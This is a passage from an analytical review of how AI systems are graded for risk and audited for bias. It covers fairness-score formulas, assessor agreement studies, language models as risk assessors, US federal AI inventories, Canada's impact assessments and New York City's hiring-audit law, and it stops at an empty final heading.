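Researchers have combined fairness metrics in several other ways. *FairTabGen* (2025), on synthetic health data, takes a plain average of three gaps. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) combines accuracy and fairness into a single distance from the best possible values, because one model can do better than another on one metric and worse on the next. High accuracy can therefore offset unfairness in this score. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) gives each measure an explicit weight, so readers can at least see and dispute the priorities.

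*MESD* (2026) measures whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable for different combinations of groups, and gives more weight to the worst result. In its tests on reoffending data, the score from a variance-based version could look too fair and hide the worst-off group.

The choice of formula can determine whether balancing the German data raises or lowers the fairness score. With a plain average, balancing raises the score from 0.899 to 0.941, which looks even better than the published result. If the score depends only on the worst metric, balancing lowers it from 0.867 to 0.833.

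Results also vary with the sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates two causes of this variation by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from standard datasets. One set of tests trains a new model on each sample. The other keeps the same model and changes only the people used to measure its fairness. The second kind of variation matters most to a certifier, because the same product can get different results. The paper proposes reporting a worst-case estimate of unfairness alongside the measured one.

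The score also depends on how people are grouped. Agarwal and colleagues put everyone in the Adult data who wasn't white into one group. Suppose a model selects 20% of white people, 10% of Black people and 30% of Asian people. If there are as many Black people as Asian people, their combined rate is also 20%, and the index for race could be zero.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) is less informative. It reports strong disagreement between metrics for two face recognition models, but it groups people by the first letter of their names, so the groups have no social meaning. In the paper's example, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Yet the disagreement index, calculated as the paper defines it, is about 0.91 for these figures, not far below the 0.99 to 1.14 that Alsayed reports. This is because the formula treats a high error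 rate like high accuracy, so it registers disagreement even when the metrics rank the groups identically.

### No experiment varied the risk grade

The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues provide no evidence that grading improves bias testing, because neither group gave its models different risk grades and tested them to different depths.

A risk grade could have changed the verdicts. A 20% tolerance band for low-risk systems would lower the pass mark to 0.8, and four of the seven cases from 2022 would pass. A 5% band for high-risk systems would raise the pass mark to 0.95, and none would pass. The measured gaps would be the same under either band, because a stricter limit doesn't make a test better at finding bias.

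A more useful experiment would be to plant known biases in a set of models, such as a lower approval rate for older women. Assessors would grade the models' intended uses with the questionnaire, and the grade would determine how many people and which combinations of groups to test. The researchers could then count how many of the planted biases testers found at each depth of testing, and check whether the missed ones were in low-risk uses, where they would do less harm.

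### One number or every metric

Agarwal and colleagues argue for a single score because different users apply different metrics, which makes systems hard to compare. A hospital choosing between ten products can rank them by one number much more easily than by 50. A fixed formula also leaves a developer less room to pick a flattering metric.

The comparison is only as reliable as the agreement on what goes into the score, and even published papers disagree on that. A reader who saw only the score's rise from 0.896 to 0.914 would also conclude that balancing had made the German model fairer.

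Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every metric they test, because an auditor who can choose which to report can hide real bias. A full list lets readers recalculate the score and notice when two gaps cancel each other out. But it can be too long to use. With five metrics for each of six attributes, a buyer gets 30 figures, and the seller will probably advertise the best one.

A report can reasonably give the combined score first, followed by its formula, the individual metrics, the group sizes and the largest gap. The score is good enough to identify a system like the original Adult model, which needs attention under any formula. A certificate would be safer if it required a pass on the one metric that matters most for the use. A bank would then have to approve creditworthy men and women at similar rates, and perfectly balanced training data could not make up for failing to do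 so.

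## Studies of people filling in risk questionnaires

A risk grade depends on who answers the questions, whereas a fairness metric gives the same result to anyone who uses the same data and formula. If two careful employees would grade the loan model differently, the depth of its bias test depends on which of them the bank asks.

### Forty per cent of systems without a clear grade

The appliedAI Initiative (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the EU's AI Act. It rated 19 as high risk, 44 as low risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore be anything from 18% to 58%.

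The risk classification was unclear where the drafts used vague terms. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high risk, but in accounting and finance, seven of ten were hard to classify. For example, the drafts covered law enforcement on behalf of a public authority, but it was uncertain whether this included a bank's legally required checks for money laundering.

The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the results, acknowledges that thin descriptions of some systems contributed to the unclear cases. The sample also consists mainly of industrial systems and leans towards Germany and the EU. Each system received only one verdict, so the study can't show how often two teams would disagree.

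The 2023 study did not consider the exceptions that the final Act added for listed systems that pose no significant risk. These exceptions may settle some cases, but people can also disagree about whether each one applies. The European Commission's draft guidelines may help too, though WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that their list of examples is not exhaustive.

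### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors grade 100 systems in roughly the proportions that appliedAI found. Both recognise 20 systems as high risk and 40 as low risk, and each tosses a coin for the remaining 40. On average, their grades look like this:

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: high** | 30 | 10 |
| **First assessor: low** | 10 | 50 |

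They agree on 80 systems, but part of that is luck. Each assessor calls 40% of the systems high risk and 60% low risk. Two people who handed out grades at random in those proportions would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every application gets the same grade. If two assessors each independently call a random 95% of systems low risk, they will agree on about 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.

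On scales with more than two grades, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when two assessors choose grades that are close but not identical. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Of 30 pairs of scores, 18 were identical and 11 were one level apart. The weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much partial credit it gave.

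Giving partial credit for near misses when measuring agreement can make a questionnaire with cut-offs look more reliable than it is. In Canada, a difference of one level can decide whether a human has to make the final decision. These two assessors differed about as often as two assessors would if each misjudged a fifth of the answers by a point. In the earlier example, that rate of error was often enough to turn a high grade near the cut-off into a medium one.

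The security assessors disagreed mostly about controls they could read about in a document but not inspect directly. The same dispute can arise with bias questionnaires, where one assessor may give credit for a written testing procedure while another wants to see a test result. The security framework assigns the lower score in ambiguous cases, so an organisation gets less credit for a safeguard it can't demonstrate.

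### Twenty questions, eight cases

In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues tested whether a set of questions helps people agree. They asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to grade eight AI systems under the draft AI Act. Each person graded four systems unaided and then the other four with a guide of 20 questions. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases covered by the Act, such as a spam filter. The other half were systems that researchers had found hard to classify, such as a robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment.

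Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of assessors.

| | Unaided | With the 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades, obvious cases | 66% | 72% |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Average time per case | 96 seconds | 103 seconds |

The gain in accuracy on the obvious cases, with 32 grades in each column, is only two more correct answers, one from the participants with a legal background and one from the rest. On the hard cases, agreement fell almost to the level of chance. A likely reason is that each question is another point on which two people can disagree, and one different answer can lead to a different class.

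The guide saved time for people who did not know the Act but slowed down those who did. Everyone used it second, after some practice, and the sample is too small to settle much. The result is still discouraging for risk grading, because few people need a questionnaire to recognize that a spam filter is harmless, and a bank or a regulator would want help with the hard cases.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, ran a larger study using the final text of the Act. They built an online questionnaire and tried it with 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Researchers watched 11 of them grade their own systems, and the other 67 worked alone.

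Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asks whether another EU product law already requires an outside check. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of 20 laws, more than an engineer is likely to have. Some of the people observed misread the question about banned practices. They imagined how someone might misuse the system instead of considering its intended purpose, so they often reached the wrong risk class.

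Participants opened definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. They rated having an expert available more highly than any other feature, but only 9% of the 67 opened the expert's contact details. People who misunderstand a question may not realise that they need an expert. Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and use of help but did not check whether the 67 grades were correct, so their results cannot distinguish confident correct answers from confident wrong ones.

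Assessors with different training can catch each other's mistakes. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), a team classified German AI products by risk under the draft Act. Only the computer scientists spotted some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scholar spotted others. A company that sends its questionnaire to only one department could miss such cases.

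### Experts disagree too

People with legal training also disagree when they assess AI systems. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six lawyers, law graduates and law students judge 120 invented extracts from the documentation of high-risk systems. Three of them read each extract and rated the probability that the system complied with one article of the AI Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement (alpha) was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions.

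Much of the disagreement came from two people, one of whom tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79. A practice round in which everyone grades the same cases could expose such habits before they affect a real system. One lenient reviewer could make a big difference where only one is required, as at Canada's Levels II and III.

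For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so anyone who saw only the median would conclude that the system almost certainly complied. If the report included all three ratings, readers would at least have a reason to ask what the dissenter had noticed.

Practice can't fix some disagreements between assessors. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three experts agreed poorly when they rated AI for mental health. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and they did so consistently, because they held different views of what such a system should do. An average of their scores may therefore not reflect any expert's opinion. Assessors of a loan model could likewise differ over whether a wrongful refusal is a moderate or a severe harm. Clearer wording would help only if someone with the authority to decide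 how severe the harm is wrote that decision into the questionnaire.

### What people do after answering

A risk questionnaire might be useful even if its grade is unreliable, provided that answering the questions makes developers more careful. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which ethical guidelines had little influence on developers' decisions. Questionnaires might have more influence because developers have to answer questions about a particular system.

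In an early study of fairness checklists, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners in 2020. Based on what practitioners expected of such checklists, they concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who push for fairness, although much would depend on the organisation's culture.

*AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes how ten European companies tried out a prototype law in autumn 2020 through Open Loop, a programme that Facebook initiated and supported. Each company chose one of its own AI applications, identified its risks and proposed ways to reduce them. The companies first worked from the legal text alone and later received a playbook with a step-by-step method and lists of values and harms.

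Only half of the companies were confident that they could comply based on the legal text. Most gave more attention to technical risks, such as biased data or poor performance, than to wider effects on fairness and people's wellbeing. Many also failed to judge how much risk would remain after their safeguards, or how severe the risks were, and an assessment that leaves out severity is a poor basis for a grade.

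After reading the playbook, all the companies said they would change their assessments. That is good evidence that examples affect answers, but it doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate or that anyone changed a product. Andrade and Kontschieder recommended a procedure for assessing risk instead of fixed lists of high-risk sectors. Facebook had a stake in that debate. The trial did not compare the two approaches, and the EU later chose a list.

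In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) measured opinions before and after students filled in an impact assessment. In an 80-minute class, 38 students worked in teams, playing roles such as product manager and machine learning scientist. Each team used an assessment from Canada's government, the US government's CIO Council or Microsoft. Half of the teams assessed a video chatbot for job interviews, and the others assessed a general-purpose version of the chatbot.

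| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half of the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their new concerns tended to match the form they had used. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several students who used the American form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about children. A questionnaire that asks about caste or disability might therefore make a team more likely to include them in its bias test.

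The study had no group that only discussed the product for 80 minutes, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the changes. Johnson and Heidari did not run significance tests or measure whether teams with the same form gave the same answers. The students also lacked the practical knowledge of a real product team.

Several users of the Canadian form could not understand its score. One wanted to go back through the answers and "see what alternative choices would result in a lower score". This user may not have meant to game the form, but a department scoring just above a cut-off could use such a feature to get below it. The form showed the score at the bottom of the web page, so users could already experiment by changing their answers.

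Longer questionnaires cover more risks but take more effort. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's, and reduced them to 245. They used selections from the bank to interview the teams behind eight AI projects at an Australian research organisation. The questions turned up risks that the teams had overlooked. One project leader, who was using AI to discover drugs, had not considered who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories.

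The teams found the number of questions excessive for some projects, and teams on early-stage projects could not answer questions about accuracy. Lee and colleagues then matched the questions to stages of development. They also selected 42 questions for an investor assessment framework, in a project involving 28 companies. Lee and colleagues were evaluating their own product, and these case studies show that the questions can start useful conversations but do not show that two interviewers would reach the same grade.

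### Language models as assessors

A language model can read a system's documentation and propose a grade in seconds. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), the risk class chosen by a model matched the judgement of the researchers and outside experts for 90% of 138 uses of AI. In all 14 disagreements, the experts found too little information to choose a class and the model chose low risk. These 14 uses were nearly a quarter of those that the model put in the limited or low classes. Choosing low risk in these cases has the same effect as Canada's instruction to pick the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown.

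Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, gave a fairly small model 339 invented scenarios and the relevant parts of the AI Act. The model recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios but only 29% of those with minimal risk, because it put too many in the limited-risk class. This may be partly due to errors in the labels, which came from the instructions used to generate the scenarios. Those instructions defined limited risk partly by the Act's article on data quality, which applies only to high-risk systems.

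Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same 120 extracts that their legal experts had rated. Weighted kappa between each model and the median expert ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 113 extracts within one point of the median. We can't conclude from this that models agree with experts better than experts agree with each other, because a median of three ratings is steadier than a single rating, and agreement among the experts was measured with alpha rather than kappa. The weakest model, o3 mini, was much more lenient than the experts, scoring 65 systems above their median and two below it. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

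More recently, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems' knowledge of the law with 110 questions about the AI Act. Five of the systems were built for regulatory or similar work. The best systems answered about 90% of the questions fully correctly, and the worst answered 63%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a basic document search scored 89%, so a good result did not require a specialist product.

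The two questions that the systems failed most often concern risk grades. One asks whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for a use on the Act's high-risk list is high risk. The answer key requires a clear no, so "not necessarily" counted as a failure, and the systems' answers were marked wrong in 45 of 48 judgements. Yet "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because a listed system that profiles people is always high risk. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the preference of whoever wrote the key. A low score can mean that the question has no agreed answer, as it can with human assessors.

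The systems were also asked when a provider may use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Their answers often left out the need to comply with data protection law. A bank that relied on such an answer could break data protection law while trying to comply with another law.

None of these tests had a model complete a scored questionnaire about a real system. The loan bank's documents may state that an officer reviews every refusal, but a model can't determine from them whether the officer ever overturns one. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a favourable result. With an automated assessor, a company could quickly test many versions of a description and submit the one with the lowest grade. For now, a model seems more useful for finding contradictions between a person's answers and the documents than for setting the grade.

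### Measuring bias after the questionnaire

Researchers have mostly measured agreement, time, confidence and whether people consider a form useful. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), for example, describes interviews in which eight practitioners and five compliance experts judged whether a report contained the necessary information. None of the studies in this section checked whether graded systems, once in use, treated groups more equally than ungraded ones.

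Researchers could adapt the design of *Privy* (2025), a study of privacy assessments, to test how graded questionnaires affect bias. *Privy* randomly assigned 24 practitioners to use either a language-model tool or a template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the finished assessments without knowing which method each practitioner had used. In a bias study, some development teams could fill in a graded questionnaire while others spent the same amount of time in open discussion. Outside testers would then measure gaps between demographic groups in the finished models' results, without knowing which teams had used the questionnaire.

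If half of the models normally fell outside the tolerance band, such a trial would need 385 teams in each group to detect a questionnaire that reduced that share to 40%, or 55 teams in each group if it reduced the share to 25%. These figures come from the sample-size formula used earlier for selection rates.

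## What public registers, published bias audits and official audits show

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence from real use is what governments and employers have published about their own systems. Canada publishes its impact assessments, the US government lists its uses of AI, and New York City makes employers post bias audits of hiring tools. Official auditors have also checked how well some of these arrangements work.

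### Canada's published assessments

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canadian departments had published 22 Algorithmic Impact Assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the Directive took effect. Nearly half came from the immigration department. An earlier article in The Conversation, *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, had counted 18. About four a year seems low for a whole federal government, but we can't tell from the count how many departments broke the rule without knowing how many systems the Directive covers.

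The assessments cover different kinds of systems, including tools for veterans' disability benefits, air cargo screening and visitor visas. Search results on the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal show each assessment's publisher, dates and keywords but not its impact level, so counting the Level III systems requires opening each document.

One of these documents, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what appears to be a tool that sorts employment insurance work, gives enough detail for a reader to confirm its arithmetic. The tool has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and its grade is Level I. The duties in the document match the 2023 rules, under which the maximum scores were 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, the tool has 24% of the risk points and 63% of the mitigation points. That mitigation percentage is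 too low for the discount, which is consistent with the final score of 30.

The tool's score is also just below Level II. Three more risk points, which a single answer can add, would have raised it to 26%, and the department would then have needed an expert reviewer and a Gender-based Analysis Plus.

Evidence about how systems treat different groups is harder to find. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye he was surprised to find a Gender-based Analysis Plus published alongside the assessment of a tool that sorts applications for youth work permits. He and other lawyers had requested such documents before with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Country of origin can be a proxy for race, so a tester would want to know this before choosing which groups to compare. The government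 may now be publishing more of these documents. The Government of Canada's August 2025 entry for facial recognition in the passport programme has keywords for both peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus.

Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the questionnaire, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and he thought technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the task. He and a colleague said quality improves when lawyers and specialists in the programme take part. This fits the German study, in which lawyers and computer scientists each spotted high-risk systems that the other group missed. Departments do not have to consult Deshaies's team.

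The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says departments must also review their published assessments on a schedule, and can change a system's level only by completing a new assessment. The modification dates on the Government of Canada's portal don't reliably show whether departments do this. Six entries from five organisations were all last modified between November 20 and 22, 2024, which looks more like a bulk edit of the website than six reassessments.

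On November 28, 2025, the government added a broader list, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register includes systems that make no decisions about the public, such as an assistant that answers civil servants' questions about travel expenses. The OECD's page on that assistant describes the register as an early version, assembled from existing sources such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and requests for government records. If a department never assessed a system and no other source mentioned it, the register would omit it too.

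### High-impact uses in US agencies

The US government's list is much longer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the exact total as 3,611 but puts the number of agencies at 56 and the growth at 105%, which it measures from a lower 2024 figure. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman said the agency had started to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

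Agencies graded 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the government's file, breaks the figures down by agency. These are some of them, with percentages added:

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
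| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA's low share is plausible because most of its systems are still in research. The spokeswoman also said three had looked potentially high-impact until the agency assessed them. The difference between the two health agencies is harder to explain. Brookings counted 166 health and medical uses at Veterans Affairs and 89 at Health and Human Services. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so more of its tools probably affect patients directly, but a gap of 215 to 2 suggests the agencies also interpret the definition differently.

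### Two words that remove a grade

Agencies put another 110 uses in a new class for systems they presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. That is about one for every four they kept as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies said they did so because the AI was not the "principal basis" for an outcome, a definition she called extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether a system meets this test, because AI often informs a human who then decides. She would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

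Her question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover many trivial tools. Another FedScoop article reports that agencies were supposed to assess an AI's output and potential risks whether or not a human oversaw the decision. An agency that removes the grade only because an officer reads the file has therefore misunderstood the instructions.

The change of definition affected relatively few systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high grade and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, and some of the downgraded tools help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades with the "principal basis" argument. Eight other uses, including some in medical diagnosis and health care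 billing, gained a high grade.

More grades changed around April 3, 2026, the deadline for having safeguards in place for high-impact systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Energy Department had regraded two general-purpose Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact tools out of use or back to development.

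Some of these changes were probably right, since an assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be the principal basis for anything important. But the timing warrants an explanation, because a lower grade removes the duty to test just as the deadline arrives. Agencies rarely used the official alternative of waiving a safeguard and reporting the waiver publicly. One of the few waivers FedScoop found was for an Energy Department search tool that was not graded as high-impact.

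Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted safeguard information it had already published. The department did explain one other downgrade, of a visa database with facial recognition, saying that officers use it only as an advanced search function. Tom Bowman, a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that every downgrade should come with at least a written justification. Writing one would take an agency very little effort, and without it a reader can't tell whether the downgrade corrected a mistake or was a way to avoid the requirements for riskier systems.

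The department also raised the grade of an airport screening tool and described its safeguards, so regrading can work in both directions.

### What the inventory records about testing

High-impact systems come with eight safeguards that agencies should report on. AI Analytics sorted the answers for all 445 systems, and these are five of the eight:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
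|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

AI Analytics stresses that a blank answer does not mean that nobody tested the system. Many of the 445 systems were also not in use yet, so their agencies may not have been required to test them. Veterans Affairs, for example, had only about 90 of its high-impact tools in operation in April. Brookings' figure is more informative because it covers systems in use. Over 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

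Agencies have filled some of the gaps since then. Veterans Affairs completed the fields for its 90 tools, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. NASA's updated entry for its only high-impact system showed that the independent review was still incomplete, although a spokesperson had told FedScoop that the system had the proper guardrails.

Even complete answers would reveal little about bias, because none of the eight safeguards is a comparison between groups. Friedler was disappointed that Veterans Affairs described its safeguards in less detail in 2025 than in 2024, but she accepted that the department might still be taking the same care without reporting it.

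### Systems that never enter the list

The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and many ordinary commercial products. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) considered it impracticable to list every commercial product, so its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common types of commercial AI without listing each use, unless it is high-impact. An agency that wrongly decides a commercial tool is not high-impact may therefore never have to list it, which would leave outsiders no entry to question.

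FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its inventory is incomplete because legal restrictions prevent it from sharing some information. These omissions probably matter more for bias than the missing office software, since police tools can affect someone's liberty.

Some entries are also late or wrong. Homeland Security's July update gave June 2025 as the start date for a translation tool used in immigration interviews, but its previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet in use. The public learned roughly a year late that this high-impact system was operating. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for 2022.

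New York City has similar problems with AI in its own agencies. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, criticised the city's governance of AI in 2023 and checked again in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April the city had started to assess the risks of its AI tools, but on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. Those may still be a small part of the total.

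A voluntary assessment is a poor way to identify risk, because the agencies that volunteer may well be the careful ones. The city must now set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate its agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in August that it was moving ahead and had budgeted for six positions.

### Searching 391 employers for bias audits

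New York has a stricter rule for private employers that use hiring tools. They must have the tools independently audited every year and publish the results on their websites. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how this worked four months after the law took effect in July 2023. They trained 155 students to search as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell University graduates.

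| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, so they may have missed some audits that were on the websites. Earlier counts also varied with who did the search. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found five companies' results in September 2023, although Wright and colleagues had already collected audits from 14 employers in the law's first month.

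Employers have published few audits, but this doesn't necessarily mean that many are violating the law. Each employer decides whether its tool carries enough weight in hiring for the law to cover it, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

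The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 267 employers with openings in the city used a tool that the law covered. The students found audits posted by 14 of them. If only those 14 used a covered tool, compliance was 100%. If 140 did, it was 10%.

Wright and colleagues also asked employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it avoided such tools for jobs in New York to comply. An audit requirement can therefore change which tools companies use even when there is no audit to read. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

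### What the published audits found

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. They suspected that employers were keeping poor results private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

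Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, found over hundreds of hours in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted low ratios rather than audits containing them, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, as in the earlier study, and an audit contained 20 independent ratios, about 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The 53% also includes audits whose low ratios could be due to chance in small groups. All the low ratios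 involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

Missing data may matter more than the reported ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would fall to 45 out of 140, and the ratio to 0.64. If all 40 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.21.

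By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the applicants with unknown race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Because this range is so wide, a ratio of 0.90 is not reassuring when many applicants are unknown.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. Auditors may use test data if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores tend to look equal across groups whether or not the tool is biased. Another auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

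### An official audit of the enforcement

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

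The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. They noted that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could show how many employers should have published one but didn't. To find out, the department would have to ask employers without an audit which tools they use and how much weight they give them. Wright and colleagues thought the law didn't allow the department to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it did, but that the department rarely used this power.

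The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. The main weakness in enforcement therefore remains, because an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt still has little reason to expect the department to check. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

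### Whether anyone was treated more fairly

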